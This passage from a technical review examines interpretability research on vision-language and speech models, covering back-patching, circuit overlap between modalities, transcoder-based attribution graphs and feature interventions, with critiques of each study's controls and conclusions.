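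When an analyst tries that many settings, the best one will usually show a gain by luck alone. The paper mentions no separate prompts for testing the chosen setting, so the average gain of 4.6 points is probably somewhat too high. A gain of 0.3 points on 1,265 factual questions is about four questions, too few to mean much. Pixtral's gain on sentiment is about 44 of 245 pictures, which is much harder to explain by chance.

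A second doubt is that back-patching might help because the image tokens get additional processing when they go through some layers twice, and not because they become more like text. As a control, the researchers back-patched the text prompts. If additional processing were enough, text should gain as much as images, but it gained less in roughly 79% of cases. The clearest exceptions were factual recall in Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3, where text gained at least as much as images for more than half of the layer pairs.

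This control favours the researchers' explanation on several tasks. On text, all three models already scored above 97% on sentiment, and two scored about 99% on arithmetic. Their accuracy on text could barely rise, so accuracy on images could rise more even if the benefit came entirely from additional processing. A fairer control would use text tasks on which the model is about as accurate as it is on images.

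Repeating the patch up to ten times lowered accuracy after the first application in all but one combination of model and task, so more processing helps only up to a point. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls because each repetition produces states less like those the later layers normally receive.

### The same tests on speech

Cho, Yoo and colleagues applied all of these tests to text and speech in *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026). They used Qwen2-Audio-7B and an 8-billion-parameter version of Ultravox. Each question was about a fact in a short sentence, such as how many times someone had married. The model received the sentence as text or as computer-generated speech and chose between two answers. To find the circuits, they used counterfactuals that changed only the key fact, for example from "three times" to "two times", whereas Nikankin and colleagues had used a random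 prompt with a different answer.

| Positions | Overlap, text and image | Overlap, text and speech | Effect of swapping, in both studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Close to 0 | About 0.01 in Qwen2-Audio, above 0.40 in Ultravox | Faithfulness falls to near the random level |
| Query | 0.12 | 0.54 to 0.68 | Little change |
| Last position | 0.38 | 0.66 to 0.89 | Little change |

The result of the swaps was replicated, but the low overlap at the query positions was not. The overlap may have been higher because speech resembles text more than a picture does, since the spoken and written sentences contain the same words in the same order. The closely matched counterfactuals and the choice between two labelled answers could also have raised it. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* similarly notes that, because its own text tasks have yes-or-no answers, shared components may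 handle the answer rather than the evidence.

Overlap is a poor guide to whether one set of components can replace another. Ultravox's data parts overlap by more than 0.40 but aren't interchangeable, while the query parts in the image study are interchangeable despite overlapping by only 0.12.

Cho and colleagues also used back-patching when text and speech contradicted each other. They chose the layers using a small subset of the data, which is better than reporting the best result on all of it. Across eight languages, the share of answers that followed the speech rose from 0.30 to 0.46 in Qwen2-Audio and from 0.41 to 0.48 in Ultravox. Back-patching could raise this share just by making the speech signal stronger, without helping the model understand the speech better.

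### Facts that the model recognizes too late

Back-patching was weakest on factual recall, which Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) studied more closely in *Too Late to Recall*. They point out that to answer which country a photographed glacier is in, the model has to recognize the glacier and then recall the country. In text, early MLP layers help retrieve this fact from the glacier's name. If the model recognizes the photographed glacier only in later layers, the MLPs that could have retrieved the fact have already run.

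Venhoff and colleagues found this problem in three LLaVA models but not in Gemma-3-12B or Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For both names and images in those two models, attribution patching identified early layers at the tokens for the person or thing, and middle to late layers at the last token. Nikankin and colleagues had found almost no overlap between the text and image circuits at the data positions in the same Gemma model. Both results can be right, because Venhoff and colleagues scored whole attention and MLP layers, and one MLP layer can use different neurons for a name and a photograph. This explanation also fits *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, which reports separate visual and semantic representations deep into the smaller Gemma 3 model.

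The two studies also differ on whether Gemma-3-12B is less accurate on images than on text. Nikankin and colleagues measured 80.7% accuracy on text and 66.5% on images, whereas Venhoff and colleagues measured 40% on both. Venhoff and colleagues used different questions and counted only images that the model had identified correctly. Much of the gap that Nikankin and colleagues found may therefore come from failures to recognize the person or landmark rather than to recall the fact.

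For each LLaVA model, the researchers then took 100 questions that it had answered wrongly but the text model it was built on had answered correctly. Back-patching corrected 13% of these answers on average. Copying early MLP outputs from the text model's run into the VLM corrected 35% at a carefully chosen position and 16% at random positions. Back-patching did no better than this random control, though the researchers used one fixed set of layers per model and did not search for the best set.

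The 35% figure is also somewhat generous, because the method chose the position that most favoured the text model's answer, which was correct for every one of these questions. And the copied outputs came from a run with the name in the prompt, so they may already have contained the fact. Still, the result suggests that LLaVA lacks something that the early layers supply when the input is text, and that moving its own late image states doesn't restore.

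### Where else the gap could arise

When a vision-language model (VLM) miscounts objects in an image, the error may arise after the model has processed the image. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small VLM to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 stones on a Go board. It counted text perfectly up to 99, but its accuracy fell to zero on boards with 50 or more stones.

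A simple classifier could still recover the right number of stones from the image encoder's output, even at 120 stones, though it was trained only on boards with up to 49. The model could also determine, with over 70% accuracy, whether a board with 50 to 99 stones had as many stones as a list had characters. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model represents the quantity in a usable form but can't connect it to the right number word.

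That places the failure closer to the answer than the data positions are. But their test requires numbers that the model has never seen paired with pictures, while Nikankin and colleagues' prompts contained only seven objects, well within the range a large VLM has seen in training, so the two kinds of counting error could have different causes.

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, question whether image tokens change much inside the decoder. In PaliGemma, an image token's states in neighbouring layers were very similar, with cosine similarity falling to about 0.91 late in the model. Copying image states from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17 hardly changed the model's predictions, while doing the same with text tokens changed them drastically. If early and late image states are nearly the same, back-patching should do very little.

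The evidence is weaker than it looks. A similarity of 0.91 corresponds to an angle of about 24 degrees, and such changes can add up over many layers. PaliGemma's decoder has only 18 layers, so by layer 15 most of the image information used for the answer may already have reached the last token. Replacing the image tokens that late would then have little effect even if their content had changed completely. The text tokens in this comparison include the last one, which determines the answer directly. When Shanbhag and colleagues copied early image states into the middle layers instead, predictions changed more than four times as much, though still moderately. Moving the middle-layer states back to the early layers, and measuring accuracy on questions not used to choose the layers, would test the late-alignment account in PaliGemma more directly.

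## Circuits made of learned features: attribution graphs for text and images

A neuron would count as shared in Nikankin and colleagues' overlap scores even if it responded to number words in the text and to striped fabric in the picture. Since 2024, researchers have tried to avoid this problem by training additional networks that split a model's activations into features with clearer meanings, then building circuits from those features.

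*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, attributes neurons with many meanings to superposition, the usual explanation. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many concepts. When Ameisen and colleagues used a language model to grade how interpretable different units were, learned features scored much better than neurons, even after they discarded the neurons' weaker activations, which are harder to interpret.

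### Replacing an MLP layer with features

A sparse autoencoder, like the one Moghadasi and Ghaderi used on GPT-2 small, describes what the model represents at one point in the network, but not how an MLP layer produced that representation. Thousands of neurons lie between the layer's input and output features, and their response to one feature depends on which others are present.

A transcoder instead learns to predict the layer's output from its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda showed in 2024 how to find circuits in language models this way. For an MLP input $x$, one common version computes

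$$z=\operatorname{TopK}\left(\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})\right),\qquad \operatorname{MLP}(x)\approx W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction one feature detects, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that feature writes. TopK keeps the largest activations and sets the others to zero. A transcoder is therefore much like a very wide MLP layer in which only a few dozen neurons are active at once. A feature always writes in the same direction, so its direct effect on a later feature is easy to calculate.

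Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the circuits. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each amplifying the next, while the cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in layer 1. The shorter circuit may be less accurate, because Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforced each other in the longer one, and the cross-layer graph omits this interaction even if the model really uses it.

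Replacing every MLP layer with transcoder features gives a "replacement model". The largest one built for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since the test excluded those where the original was more than 80% confident, but the replacement model is still a poor substitute for the original.

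### An attribution graph with three nodes

For a single prompt, the analyst can correct these disagreements by building an attribution graph:

1. Run the original model and record its activations.
2. Replace each MLP output with the active transcoder features plus an error term, which makes up the difference from the true output.
3. Freeze every head's attention weights, and the scaling factors of the normalization layers, at their values from that run.
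4. Compute the effect of each node on every later node.
5. Remove the nodes and edges that matter least.

The nodes are the active features at each token position, the token embeddings, the error terms and the output logits. With attention and normalization frozen, a feature can reach a later one only through fixed matrices. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=d_s^{\top}J\,e_t.$$

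$a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s$ is the direction that $s$ writes, and $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ detects. The matrix $J$ adds up all routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen heads. $w_{s\to t}$ is called a virtual weight because it acts like a weight between two features that no single matrix in the model connects.

This example uses "The Colosseum is in" again, with invented numbers and a two-dimensional residual stream. A "Colosseum" feature at the second token has an activation of 4 and writes in the direction (0.5, 1). An "Italy" feature at "in" detects the direction (1, 0.5). An attention head at "in" gives "Colosseum" a weight of 0.7 and copies the vector unchanged. The virtual weight between the two features is therefore 0.7 × (0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.7, and the edge is 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. If "Italy" has no other inputs, its activation is also 2.8. The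 graph's third node, after these two features, is the logit of "Rome".

| Edge | Source activation | Virtual weight | Value of the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Colosseum" feature to "Italy" feature | 4 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| "Italy" feature to "Rome" logit | 2.8 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| "Colosseum" feature to "Rome" logit | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

These edges explain a logit of 5. If the original model gives "Rome" a logit of 6, the missing 1 comes from an error node. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the analyst can't trace that part any further.

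A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of all edges, scale the inputs of each node to sum to 1, and multiply along every path to the output. In the example, the logit's inputs become 0.70 from "Italy", 0.13 from "Colosseum" and 0.17 from the error. The total influence of "Colosseum" is 0.83, with 0.13 direct and 0.70 through "Italy". They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. These thresholds are a compromise between completeness and readability. For one prompt about an acronym, pruning left 55 nodes.

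### How well the graphs predict the model

When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "calc: 36+59=", one path in its attribution graph computes the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate the size of the sum. Together they give 95. Ameisen and colleagues set the "ends in 6" features to the negative of their normal values, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 and 6 would suggest. The graph correctly showed which path the interventions would disrupt, but was less reliable for predicting the new answer.

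Labelling the features was also error-prone. Based on ordinary text examples, the researchers first thought that a feature for "6 plus 9" represented sums ending in 5. They found the mistake only by plotting the feature's activation over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and few other tasks allow such a complete check.

One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The same change had similar effects one layer later in the locally corrected replacement model and the original model, but the effects diverged over further layers. Graphs are therefore better evidence about neighbouring steps than about long chains.

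They also omit inactive features, which can matter a great deal. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the model invents an answer, the analyst needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but a feature with zero activation has no node in the graph. The researchers found the suppression by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. Analysts therefore still need contrasting inputs to answer some questions about feature circuits.

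### What frozen attention leaves out

In the Colosseum example, the attention weight of 0.7 is a constant, so the graph shows what the head copied but not why it attended to "Colosseum".

For some prompts, this omits nearly everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model chose this word because "Sally" had followed "Aunt" before. The analysis of induction heads had explained this in 2021. They concede that one might see the omission as "a kind of regression".

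An attribution graph would probably explain an indirect-object sentence less well. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work mainly by changing where the name movers attend. With attention frozen, the graph would show the name movers copying "Mary" but omit most of the computation that kept them from copying "John".

Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention frozen in their perturbation experiments, so the experiments can't measure how much a feature matters through its effect on attention. This is a particular concern for VLMs. If someone asks what is to the left of the dog, attending to the correct part of the picture may be most of the task, but an attribution graph takes the attention pattern as given and doesn't explain how the model computed it.

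### Tracing attention through pairs of features

Features can also help to explain attention. If we write each residual stream as a sum of feature directions $d$ multiplied by activations $z$, and ignore errors and scaling, a head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ becomes

$$x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j=\sum_a\sum_b z_a\,z_b\;d_a^{\top}W_{QK}\,d_b,$$

where $a$ runs over the features at $i$ and $b$ over those at $j$. Each term says how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. For the second "Aunt", one would expect a large term that pairs "this word is Aunt" at the current position with "the previous word was Aunt" at "Sally". This is the same calculation that Elhage and colleagues made with embeddings and weight matrices, but it can now include features that MLP layers have computed.

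Ameisen and colleagues suggested this approach and pointed out its main drawback, the large number of feature pairs. With a hundred active features at each of two positions, a single head has 10,000 pairs for those two positions alone. Several heads may also contribute to a behaviour, in which case no single head's pairs explain it. Because of the softmax, a pair matters only if it raises the score at one position more than at others.

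Later in 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues) introduced a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the result to attribution graphs. Some earlier work had the same goal. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) combined transcoders with the heads' OV matrices and gave an example in which single features determine where a head attends. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) identified features that the heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit use to communicate.

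*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead looks for a few directions in which a head's queries and keys match. In language models, it found such directions for categories of words and for binding, the kind of link between colours and shapes that Buzeta and colleagues studied, so this would be a natural method to try on images. None of the image studies described below explains why a head attends where it does.

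### Training transcoders on images

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* adapts attribution graphs to the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The researchers describe their framework as the first for circuit tracing in VLMs, but earlier work had already traced circuits of heads and neurons, so it is at most the first for circuits made of features.

Each of the decoder's 34 MLP layers has its own transcoder with about 164,000 features, of which only the top 48 are active at any token. The transcoders' training data consisted of 144,000 passages of 2,048 text tokens, 144,000 ImageNet photographs with captions, and 72,000 images with questions and answers from the Cauldron collection. Images appear in 60% of the examples, but each image gives only 256 tokens, so at least five sixths of the training tokens were text.

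The researchers measured each transcoder's error as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0 for a perfect copy of the MLP output. The error was lower with mixed data than with text alone in every layer, and the gap was largest in the middle layers. They took this as a sign that the model combines visual and textual information there. But they tested each transcoder on the kind of data it was trained on, so the gap might only mean that image tokens are easier to reconstruct. Testing both versions on the same images and on the same text would separate these explanations.

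Constructing a graph is cheap compared with finding out what its features mean.

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Train the 34 transcoders | About 60 hours on eight H100 GPUs |
| Compute one attribution graph | 20 minutes on one H100 |
| Compute attention maps for 28,000 images | About 2 hours on one H100, and 2 terabytes of storage |
| Find examples that activate the 1,000 or so features in one graph | 20 hours of H100 time |

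An analyst usually labels a text feature by reading passages that activate it strongly. For images, the researchers collected the pictures that activate a feature most. They also needed to know which part of each picture activated the feature, and a token's position in the grid doesn't reliably show this.

They solved this by tracing attention back through the last layers of the encoder. In each layer, they averaged the attention of the most narrowly focused heads, added a term for the information that stays in place, and rescaled the rows. Multiplying the resulting matrices gives a map of where each image token's information came from. The researchers admit that these maps can be hard to read and sometimes miss the relevant region. Because each map describes a token rather than a feature, two features active on the same image token also get the same map, even if one responds to a shape and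 the other to a colour.

For some graphs, the researchers added 20 to 100 pictures related to the one they were tracing. With 30 extra pictures of sea otters, they found the features in the graph for a sea otter picture much easier to label. If most of the new examples are sea otters, though, a feature for wet fur would look just like one for sea otters. Pictures of wet dogs and dry otters would be a better way to check which it is.

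### What the image graphs suggest

The study reports that features which respond to both a word and its picture appear only from about layer 20. Earlier features are mostly specific to one modality. This fits the finding that image tokens come to resemble text tokens late in the decoder.

The evidence from early layers is weak, however. Many early features are "dead" (they hardly ever activate), and the researchers say they have no good way to identify features for colours, patterns and other fine detail. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* also describes a low-layer feature for numerals from 0 to 5, and the researchers suggest in the supplement that vision and meaning may converge earlier for simple content. So joint features became common or easy to recognize at layer 20, but the model may well form some of them earlier.

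Other features seem to connect things by appearance. A picture of a sea otter activated a sea lion feature, and a picture of Mars activated features for rockets and space shuttles. The researchers conclude that the model preserves a separate visual space deep into the decoder and has learned visual associations between planets and spacecraft. But pictures of planets and spacecraft often have a black background, and the features may respond to that. Showing the model Mars on a white background would help test this.

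#### Arithmetic in a picture

Given a picture of "1+2" with the answer missing, the model activated visual features for the numeral 3. The graph also included a feature for groups of three objects and one for the region around 3 on a chart axis. The main text concludes that the model partly computes the sum in visual space, but the supplement suggests instead that a group of semantic features in the middle and upper layers does the addition.

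The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to tell from the graph which account is right, because a visual "3" may help to compute the answer or may only represent an answer the model has already computed. They could adapt the check that exposed the mislabelled feature in Claude by rendering many arithmetic problems as pictures and recording when each feature activates. A feature that represents the result should activate for "1+2", "2+1" and "4−1". Ablating it early and late in the decoder would then show whether the answer still depends on it.

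#### A hand with six fingers

Given an image of a hand with six fingers and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is", the model output "5". The attribution graph contained a path from the image to this output through a feature that combines the look of a hand with the number five. The model seems to have relied on a learned association between hands and the number five instead of counting the fingers.

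The paper's main text and supplement are inconsistent about what happened to "6". According to the main text, the model suppressed features for 6, but in the supplement the researchers report that they found no feature for six and that the logit of "6" was no higher than those of unrelated digits such as 7 and 1. They suspect that the encoder failed to represent the extra finger clearly.

A single attribution graph can't show whether that is right, because a "six" feature would be missing from it whether the feature was suppressed or never received any input. One could look for a "six" feature in pictures of six apples, then see what keeps it inactive on the hand. One could also test whether a simple classifier can read the number of fingers from the encoder's output, as Pang and colleagues did with stones on a Go board. If it can, the error comes from the decoder.

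#### Turning Mars into Earth

The clearest causal test used pictures of Mars and Earth with the prompt "This is the planet". When the model was shown Mars, the researchers suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated the ones they had found in Earth's graph. Later features and the final answer then changed to Earth.

This shows that moving the chosen features together was enough to change the answer. It's weaker evidence for the path in the graph, since adding enough information about Earth by any route should eventually make the model output "Earth". The researchers describe one example and judge the results by inspection. They don't report how often the exchange works or what happens when the same number of other features are exchanged. The main text refers to an appendix for detailed intervention experiments, but the supplement contains only traced circuits.

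They also ran every intervention on the replacement model, whose transcoders may introduce errors, and they don't report how often it agrees with the original Gemma. A straightforward improvement would be to repeat the Mars experiment in the original Gemma by adding the same feature directions to its residual stream.

The grouping of features is another weak point, because people decided which features belonged together, labelled the groups and drew the simplified circuits. Another team might group them differently. The researchers cite the labor involved as an obstacle to quantitative evaluation, and none of their circuits has a faithfulness score like those for circuits of heads and neurons. The study covers only one model, and the researchers suspect that Gemma's encoder and two-way attention between image tokens complicated the tracing. For now, the study's graphs are best read as hypotheses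 about individual pictures.

### Transcoders compared with autoencoders on the same model

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, trained their own transcoders for the same Gemma model. They used 40,960 features per layer and trained on 500 million tokens, 300 million of them from a stage that combined images and text. For comparison, they also trained sparse autoencoders on the MLP outputs. The two methods reconstructed those outputs almost equally well, with 4.9% and 4.8% of the variance unexplained.

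Damianos and colleagues found the same error with 64 and 128 active features per token, and a slightly higher error with 256. These results give no sign that 64 is too few, but the error is averaged over all tokens, which could hide problems with image tokens. *Prisma* (2025), a toolkit for interpreting vision models, reports that sparse autoencoders for one CLIP image encoder have about 500 or more active features per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token for GPT-2 small, which makes 48 look low for images.

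#### Which patches support a word

To find the image patches that support a word in a caption, they scored each patch. A patch's score in one layer is $\sum_i f_i\,(d_i\cdot g)$, where $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at that patch, $d_i$ is the direction the feature writes, and $g$ is the gradient of the word's logit with respect to the MLP output. They added these scores over all layers and removed the patches with the highest totals. In their examples, removing the ten patches with the highest transcoder scores lowered the word's probability more than removing the ten with the highest autoencoder scores. They concluded that transcoders describe the model's computation more faithfully.

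The formula makes this conclusion doubtful. We can rewrite the sum as

$$\sum_i f_i\,(d_i\cdot g)=\Bigl(\sum_i f_i\,d_i\Bigr)\cdot g,$$

and the part in brackets is the reconstructed MLP output without its constant term. Both methods reconstruct the same output with nearly the same accuracy. Unless the researchers dropped the signs before adding, the two patch scores can differ only because of reconstruction errors and constants. The comparison therefore says little about whether transcoder features are better units. The paper also illustrates the difference with selected pictures and gives no averages over a test set.

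As a control, they asked questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" next to an unrelated photograph. Removing the highest-scoring patches had almost no effect. The model evidently ignored the photograph, so removing any other patches would presumably have had just as little effect. Their graphs for these questions are more informative, because they show hardly any connection between image tokens and the answer.

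#### Predicting hallucinations from the shape of a graph

They also tested whether graphs for hallucinated answers differ from graphs for correct ones. They used 150 answers to questions about pictures, of which GPT-5 had labelled 100 as hallucinations and 50 as correct. A simple classifier was given five properties of each graph, including the length of its paths and how evenly activation was spread over features. Its AUC was 0.68, meaning it ranks a random hallucination above a random correct answer 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

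The most influential property was the average distance between connected tokens, which was about 64 positions for hallucinations and 70 for correct answers. Damianos and colleagues suggest that hallucinations depend on more local context. But a token near the end of a long answer is further from the image than one near the start, so the classifier may partly be detecting answer length. Comparing answers of equal length would show whether it is.

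Their last analysis counted how many kinds of token activated each transcoder feature. Only 4 of 40,960 features were active for a single kind, while half were active for 21 to 100 kinds. The researchers conclude that the features aren't monosemantic, meaning that they don't each stand for one concept. But this test is strict. A good "dog" feature should respond to "dog", "dogs", "puppy" and several breeds, so it would fail the test even though it represents one concept. The 45 features that were active for every token are harder to explain this way.

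### Changing several features at once

Interventions on groups of features are only useful if the groups behave predictably in combination. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the groups don't combine predictably. The study used a sparse autoencoder at layer 21 of Qwen3-VL-8B and questions about coloured shapes on a grid. Its "circuits" are sets of features in one layer with no connections between them, unlike the circuits described for GPT-2 small.

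One set contained features that distinguish a reasoning task from other tasks, and another contained features that distinguish complex reasoning from plain captioning. Zhou changed the features at the image tokens. If $z_j$ is a feature's activation, $f_j$ its direction and $\lambda$ the chosen scale, the formula is

$$h'=h+\sum_j(\lambda-1)\,z_j\,f_j.$$

The table shows the results on 600 questions per run, repeated with different samples. The shuffled runs used other features as a control.

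| Features changed | Scale | Change in accuracy (points) | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task set | 2.0 | +1.03 | 11.0% |
| Both sets | 0.5 | −1.67 | 14.7% |
| Task set, shuffled | 2.0 | −0.77 | 15.4% |
| Both sets, shuffled | 0.5 | −0.67 | 14.7% |

On two further samples, the task set alone gave gains of 0.50 and 0.37 points, and both sets together again gave a loss of about 1.7 points. Zhou concludes that the sets interfere, because their average directions partly oppose each other. The scales were meant to make the two changes equally large.

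The two changes match in size but not in direction. By the formula, a scale of 2 doubles the features and a scale of 0.5 halves them, so the study compares strengthening one set with weakening both. If the features help with the task, as Zhou argues, weakening them should lower accuracy even without interference. The ablation results support this reading. Setting the task set to zero changed 57% of answers and setting both sets to zero changed 77%, and halving both is a smaller change in the same direction. The conclusion needs a comparison with a scale of 1.5 for both sets, which would strengthen them by exactly the same amount.

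A scale of 1 should change nothing, but at layer 10 it lowered accuracy by 16 points, which suggests that the runs include something the formula leaves out. Perhaps the procedure also replaced the original activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. If so, each run should be compared with one at scale 1 in the same layer.

The effects are also small. A gain of 1.03 points is about six questions in 600, and in another model, InternVL3.5-8B, strengthening the task set alone lowered accuracy by 1.30 points. The losses with both sets were larger on some other benchmarks, up to 6.29 points on NLVR2, which uses natural photographs, but those runs have the same problem with the scale. It is still unclear whether visual features combine predictably, which matters for experiments that change many features together, such as the exchange of Mars and Earth.

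Shu and Li, in *Sparse Circuits of Vision Language Alignment*, instead train an autoencoder on visual and language activations jointly, so that both share one set of features. This makes the modalities easier to compare. But because the method is designed to find shared features, finding them is weaker evidence that the model itself uses them.

### The cost of cross-layer transcoders

The Gemma researchers often saw many nearly identical visual features in one graph. They suggest using cross-layer transcoders, in which one feature could replace a chain of copies in successive layers. Until recently, these were difficult to train outside large companies. The open library *circuit-tracer* computes graphs and runs interventions, but it requires transcoders that are already trained.

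In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) provide an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, generating feature descriptions with a language model, computing graphs through *circuit-tracer*, and displaying them. They trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer text model, in 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression and lower numerical precision reduced the storage needed for activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. They tested only text models.

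Gemma 3 would be considerably harder. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature needs a separate output direction for every layer it writes to, and Gemma's decoder has 34 layers of width 2,560. With the 164,000 features per layer of the Gemma study, the output directions would require about 250 billion parameters, compared with 14 billion for ordinary transcoders. Even with the 65,536 features per layer that Draye and colleagues used, they would require about 100 billion, or 25 times as many as the model under study has. The resulting graphs would still hold attention fixed, a limitation Draye and colleagues plan to address.
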